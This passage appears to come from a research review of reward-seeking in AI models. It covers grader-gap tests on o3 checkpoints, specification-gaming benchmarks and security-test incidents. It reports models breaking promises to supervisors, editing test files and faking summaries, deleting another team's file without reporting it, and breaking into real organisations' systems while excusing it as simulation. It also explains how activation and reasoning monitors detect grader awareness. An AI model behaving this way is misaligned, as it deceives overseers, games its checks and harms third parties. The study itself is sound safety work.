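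Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds when combining results from different tests, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

### The gap over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. They set graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law against one another in pairs, using three features of programming style. For these comparisons, they trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and gave every copy 14 sets of programming tasks.

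On average, later o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so o3 did not just become more responsive to authority in general.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved making a promise, but small or uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may have focused less on graders in those tasks, or may just have recalled the documents less often.

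A later checkpoint might also absorb documents better, or recall them more often because it reasons for longer. The researchers examined these and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change. Increased reward-seeking seems the most likely explanation, especially since better absorption alone should also have widened the gaps between users and OpenAI's leadership.

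### Honesty that depends on the grader

Using double quotes to please a grader does little harm, but the researchers also taught copies of the earliest and latest checkpoints opposite beliefs about honesty. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

In the test, the model could complete a programming task only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often it then broke the promise.

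| Checkpoint | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint's reasoning noted that OpenAI's leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. The checkpoint then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and made a promise it planned to break.

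The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so they did not cause its dishonesty. When it learned from them that graders reward honesty, it became honest and kept its promise more reliably than the early checkpoint did. A developer whose graders always rewarded honesty might therefore find the late checkpoint more trustworthy, until it was in a situation where it expected honesty to lose points.

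The test about falsifying logs showed the same pattern, with a small difference between the two beliefs at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one scenario. But both tests closely resembled the situations in the documents, and they don't show how the released o3 would have behaved after safety training.

### Testing the measure on known cases

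Højmark and colleagues tested a new measure of models' motives on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew, or at least had good reason to suspect, what motivated each. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users as siding slightly with graders. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already leaned toward graders.

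Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. These results matched Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

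The documents did not cover editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than one trick from the training. But the researchers compared each cheating model only with its original version. Comparing it with a third version, trained equally hard on tasks without loopholes, would have shown whether the larger gap came from the cheating or from reinforcement learning in general.

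The original gpt-oss-120b, a released model, refuses openly harmful requests, yet it sided with graders by 33 points on this feature. Good behavior in conversation evidently does not rule out some reward-seeking in code.

Højmark and colleagues mostly trained one copy for each combination of beliefs, so chance could have affected individual results. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the final rates were within four points of each other. Fully independent runs would probably vary more, since these five shared most of their documents. But the difference between 33 and 86 is far too large to be this kind of noise.

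The method has other weaknesses. Finding no gap might mean only that a model hadn't absorbed the documents, and a more capable model might notice that somebody had tampered with its beliefs. The researchers also didn't test every possible influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, which might have influenced the models more than the grader did.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of related behavior from fairly early in that model's training. In one, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. The model reasoned about whether the grader's clock showed an earlier date and how it might satisfy that grader, instead of asking the user what to do.

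Anthropic found such cases concerning because they suggested that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear examples in the final version, which made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier Claude models. As with o3 and the logs, the reasoning may have disappeared, or the model may have just stopped writing it down.

By examining a model's activations, Anthropic can partly check whether it is aware of grading without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Deliberate concealment seems less likely than simple omission, because Opus 4.8 was unusually bad at following instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning.

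Anthropic studied the subject more closely while training the model it released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for those models explains that researchers used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each programming transcript and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They distinguished merely noting that a grader exists, which was more common, from considering how to exploit it.

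Both kinds were concentrated in programming environments where another model judged the work and Anthropic thought the judge might be exploitable. In those environments, awareness increased during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer cases. The translation tool sometimes produces false content, so the researchers checked its results against a simpler method, and the two broadly agreed.

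They then weakened the activation patterns associated with graders. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward in those environments also fell, but the content of its solutions seemed to change little.

Anthropic considers these effects superficial and saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies when it weakened the patterns. But a person who admits uncertainty and is careful with instructions seems conscientious, and here the model was producing these signs partly for a judging model. Developers often use judging models to train character too. If those judges can be exploited in a similar way, character training could teach a model to display a trait more than to have it.

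The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real work, the model showed the same habits less often, although its grader awareness fell only modestly. So something besides thinking about graders also encourages these habits in training. Anthropic did this analysis on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways. It did not test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit graders in general, but suggests doing so by strengthening the patterns instead of weakening them.

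In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

### More training and harder training

These studies make it fairly likely that reinforcement learning at the scale of a leading model can increase reward-seeking. OpenAI saw more metagaming in several runs after o3, and Anthropic, using different methods, saw grader awareness grow. But the evidence on the grader gap, the best measure of whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behavior, comes from checkpoints of only one frontier run.

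It is harder to say that strong pressure was the cause. The late o3 checkpoint had received more updates than the early one, but it was also more capable, and a more capable model may be better at imagining graders however it was trained. None of these studies included a comparison run with gentler training.

A developer could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on the same tasks. The first would have a reliable grader, and the second would get weaker or less consistent rewards and train until it performed as well as the first. If both ended up with the same grader gap, the strength and consistency of the pressure would seem to matter less than what the model had learned to do. A much smaller gap in the second copy would be the first direct evidence that the difference between childhood and reinforcement learning matters in the way critics suppose.

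### Reward as an end or as a means

The grader gap can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward to protect some other goal, because when a grader is present, both do what they think it wants. The distinction matters more when grading stops, because a model with another goal would then have no reason to please anybody.

In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argued that the late o3 checkpoint was probably motivated by reward for the immediate task, reasoning that a model with a long-term plan would not expose its bad motives for the sake of an odd number in a toy problem.

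One of the researchers disagreed, because the model often didn't think it was exposing anything. It convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to use the hint. Its training up to that point had also given it little reason to avoid looking misaligned. Even a model with a long-term goal might reasonably conclude that no company would delay a release over such a small offense. Or the model might once have sought reward for some further reason, then kept seeking it out of habit without thinking about that reason.

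In principle, developers could find out which kind of reward-seeker a model is by truthfully offering it a reward for misbehaving, as Mallen proposed. But the late checkpoint responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about what the developers wanted it to think they wanted. The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks, but thought that nobody could yet tell which kind of reward-seeker it was. OpenAI began o3's safety training with the model in this state.

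## Cheating and recklessness in released models

The o3 checkpoints came from partway through training, but people use the finished model, which the developer has trained to behave well. Tests of released models can show how much cheating remains after that training. Explaining the cheating is harder, because developers rarely publish enough about how they trained a model.

### Eight chances to game a task

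*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something neither its developer nor its user wanted. Three involve coding or a command line. In two of these, the model has to solve programming problems, but one of the tests expects a wrong answer. In the third, it has to summarize several articles, and one of the files is empty.

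The other five settings need no code. In one, a sales agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. It can still reach the quota by recording a sale that the customer hasn't confirmed or one that belongs to a colleague. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to end every conversation with a link for rating its work. An agent might occasionally forget the link, so the researchers counted only how much more often it left the link out for rude customers than for friendly ones. In a third, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing the assistant. In the last two, which are multiple-choice, the model is told that a wrong or harmful answer will score highly.

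All the leading models in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. These models all date from 2025, so the rates don't describe the products people use now.

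### Before and after reasoning training

Grok and Claude differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what reinforcement learning does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore compared models with their earlier versions. In each of four pairs, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, partly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding.

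In all four pairs, the later model gamed its tasks more often than the earlier one. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a model that had gamed 10% of its tasks would now game between 13% and 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the earlier rate, and by 43% in the others.

The larger rise in coding is consistent with a learned habit, since the training included many programming tasks and some of their tests probably had flaws. But a habit of fooling test suites would not lead a model to withhold a rating link from rude customers. The smaller rise outside coding might mean that the models were paying more attention to how they would be scored. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from cheats that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training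 taught.

Some of the increase also reflects skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The pairs don't isolate reinforcement learning perfectly either, since DeepSeek also trained R1 on supervised examples. The smallest increase, 32%, was between two versions of OLMo 3. The first version had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, which both game tasks more than their predecessors do, so OLMo may have learned to do the same before its own reinforcement learning began.

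More reasoning did not reliably reduce gaming. All six models tested at different settings gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although for three of them the difference could be chance. The two Claude models gamed at or near their highest rates with no reasoning.

Telling a model not to cheat helps more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, so misunderstanding the rules can't be the whole explanation.

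### A wide spread among heavily trained models

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models, in December 2026. Its reward hacking test runs 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

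The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
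| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Heavily trained models vary widely in how often they cheat. The worst model here cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and Google's own models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. In the four pairs, reasoning training multiplied the rate of gaming by at most 2.7. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but something besides the amount of reinforcement learning probably has a large effect on how models behave.

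The obvious candidate for why released models cheat is what their training rewards. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security challenges in July 2026, and all of them tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes the institute's view that cheating depends largely on the particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is.

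An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this view more directly. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's reinforcement learning environments that they knew were open to cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly, and in simulations it attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models did anything as bad. Anthropic has also found that flawed environments are hard to keep out. When it froze its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks.

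But nobody outside the companies can say how much of the spread in Gray Swan's results comes from such differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have had more reinforcement learning than GPT-6.2 Astra, or less, or the same amount with worse graders. OpenAI may have trained Astra specifically not to cheat in situations like these. Astra may also be good enough at the tasks to complete most of them without a shortcut. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many attempts each model made in training, how many of the tasks had loopholes and what else the developer rewarded.

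A low score doesn't reveal a model's motive either. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed graders rewarded honesty. A model like that could do very well on Gray Swan's test if it guessed what the test was for.

### Break-ins during security tests

Deleting another team's file is a fairly small offense. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious situations. Several models caused harm in such situations in 2026, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases.

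In each case, a Claude model was working on a security exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but they had set up the exercise wrongly, so it could reach the internet. The model then broke into the systems of real organizations. The models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and one of the four was a research model that the company never released.

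Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, gave a fairly reassuring explanation of the first three cases: the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed the internet was simulated. In September, the company concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a real security company's database. Throughout the run, it wrote that it was in a simulation. The researchers later gave each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

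The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model now said its target might be real, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when the output included a line explicitly identifying the system as live and on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

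Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed because it had the same name as the fictional one. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. But when the researchers replayed that last part, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck.

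### Reward, habit or a human failing

These models might have been seeking reward, following an overtrained habit of finishing tasks, or showing a fault that a person could also have. One experiment with the research model seems at first to favor reward-seeking. The researchers told the model that if its environment had failed, it could end the task with a valid reason and without penalty. When they replayed the run from soon after its original target went offline, the model quit within four turns every time.

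The offer gave the models a way to stop and promised that stopping would not lower their scores, so a model could have quit for either reason. Offering an exit with a scoring penalty would help to distinguish the two. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's incident in July looks more like reward hacking, since its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test.

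The habit explanation fits another result better. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. A reward-seeker has no obvious reason to obey a rule immediately but disregard it three turns later. The model seems to have been strongly inclined to continue what it was already doing, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect.

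Ordinary users complain about similar behavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, though, and users are more likely to notice an agent doing too much than faking a test result.

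Models also cheat because other models do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had agents based on six leading models work in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which is unexpected if they were seeking reward. But they copied accepted cheats more often, so the prospect of approval evidently had some influence.

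Mythos 5 explained away evidence in a more recognizably human way. When the researchers paused the run shortly after the model chose its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said yes about 88% of the time. Within 200 actions, this fell to about 15%. It was as though the model had come to believe whatever made its earlier decision acceptable, much as Festinger and Carlsmith's students came to think better of a dull task after praising it. Its answers also depended on its audience. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the question was a private note its operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

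The resemblance is limited because Mythos 5's bias seems to have depended heavily on the text in front of it, which makes it less like a settled trait. A long run contains more text than a model can read at once, so the software sometimes replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. After the second summary, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 admitted a real-world effect rose from near zero to about 40%, whereas people don't usually give up their excuses when someone condenses their notes.

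These cases seem best described as an overtrained habit of finishing tasks, defended with human-style excuses. Reinforcement learning may not have created the excuses. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise during the runs, and the company could not identify a single cause. Models could have learned from human writing how people justify decisions they have already made.

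### Why newer models did better

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training environments are probably responsible. If so, changing what reinforcement learning rewarded corrected part of the model's character. In a separate test, adding more reinforcement learning environments that reward good conduct made biased reasoning less common.

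The newer models may also have been better at noticing that they were in a test. They took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realize they are being evaluated. Testing the models on a system they couldn't tell from a real one would help settle this, but researchers can't responsibly use real companies.
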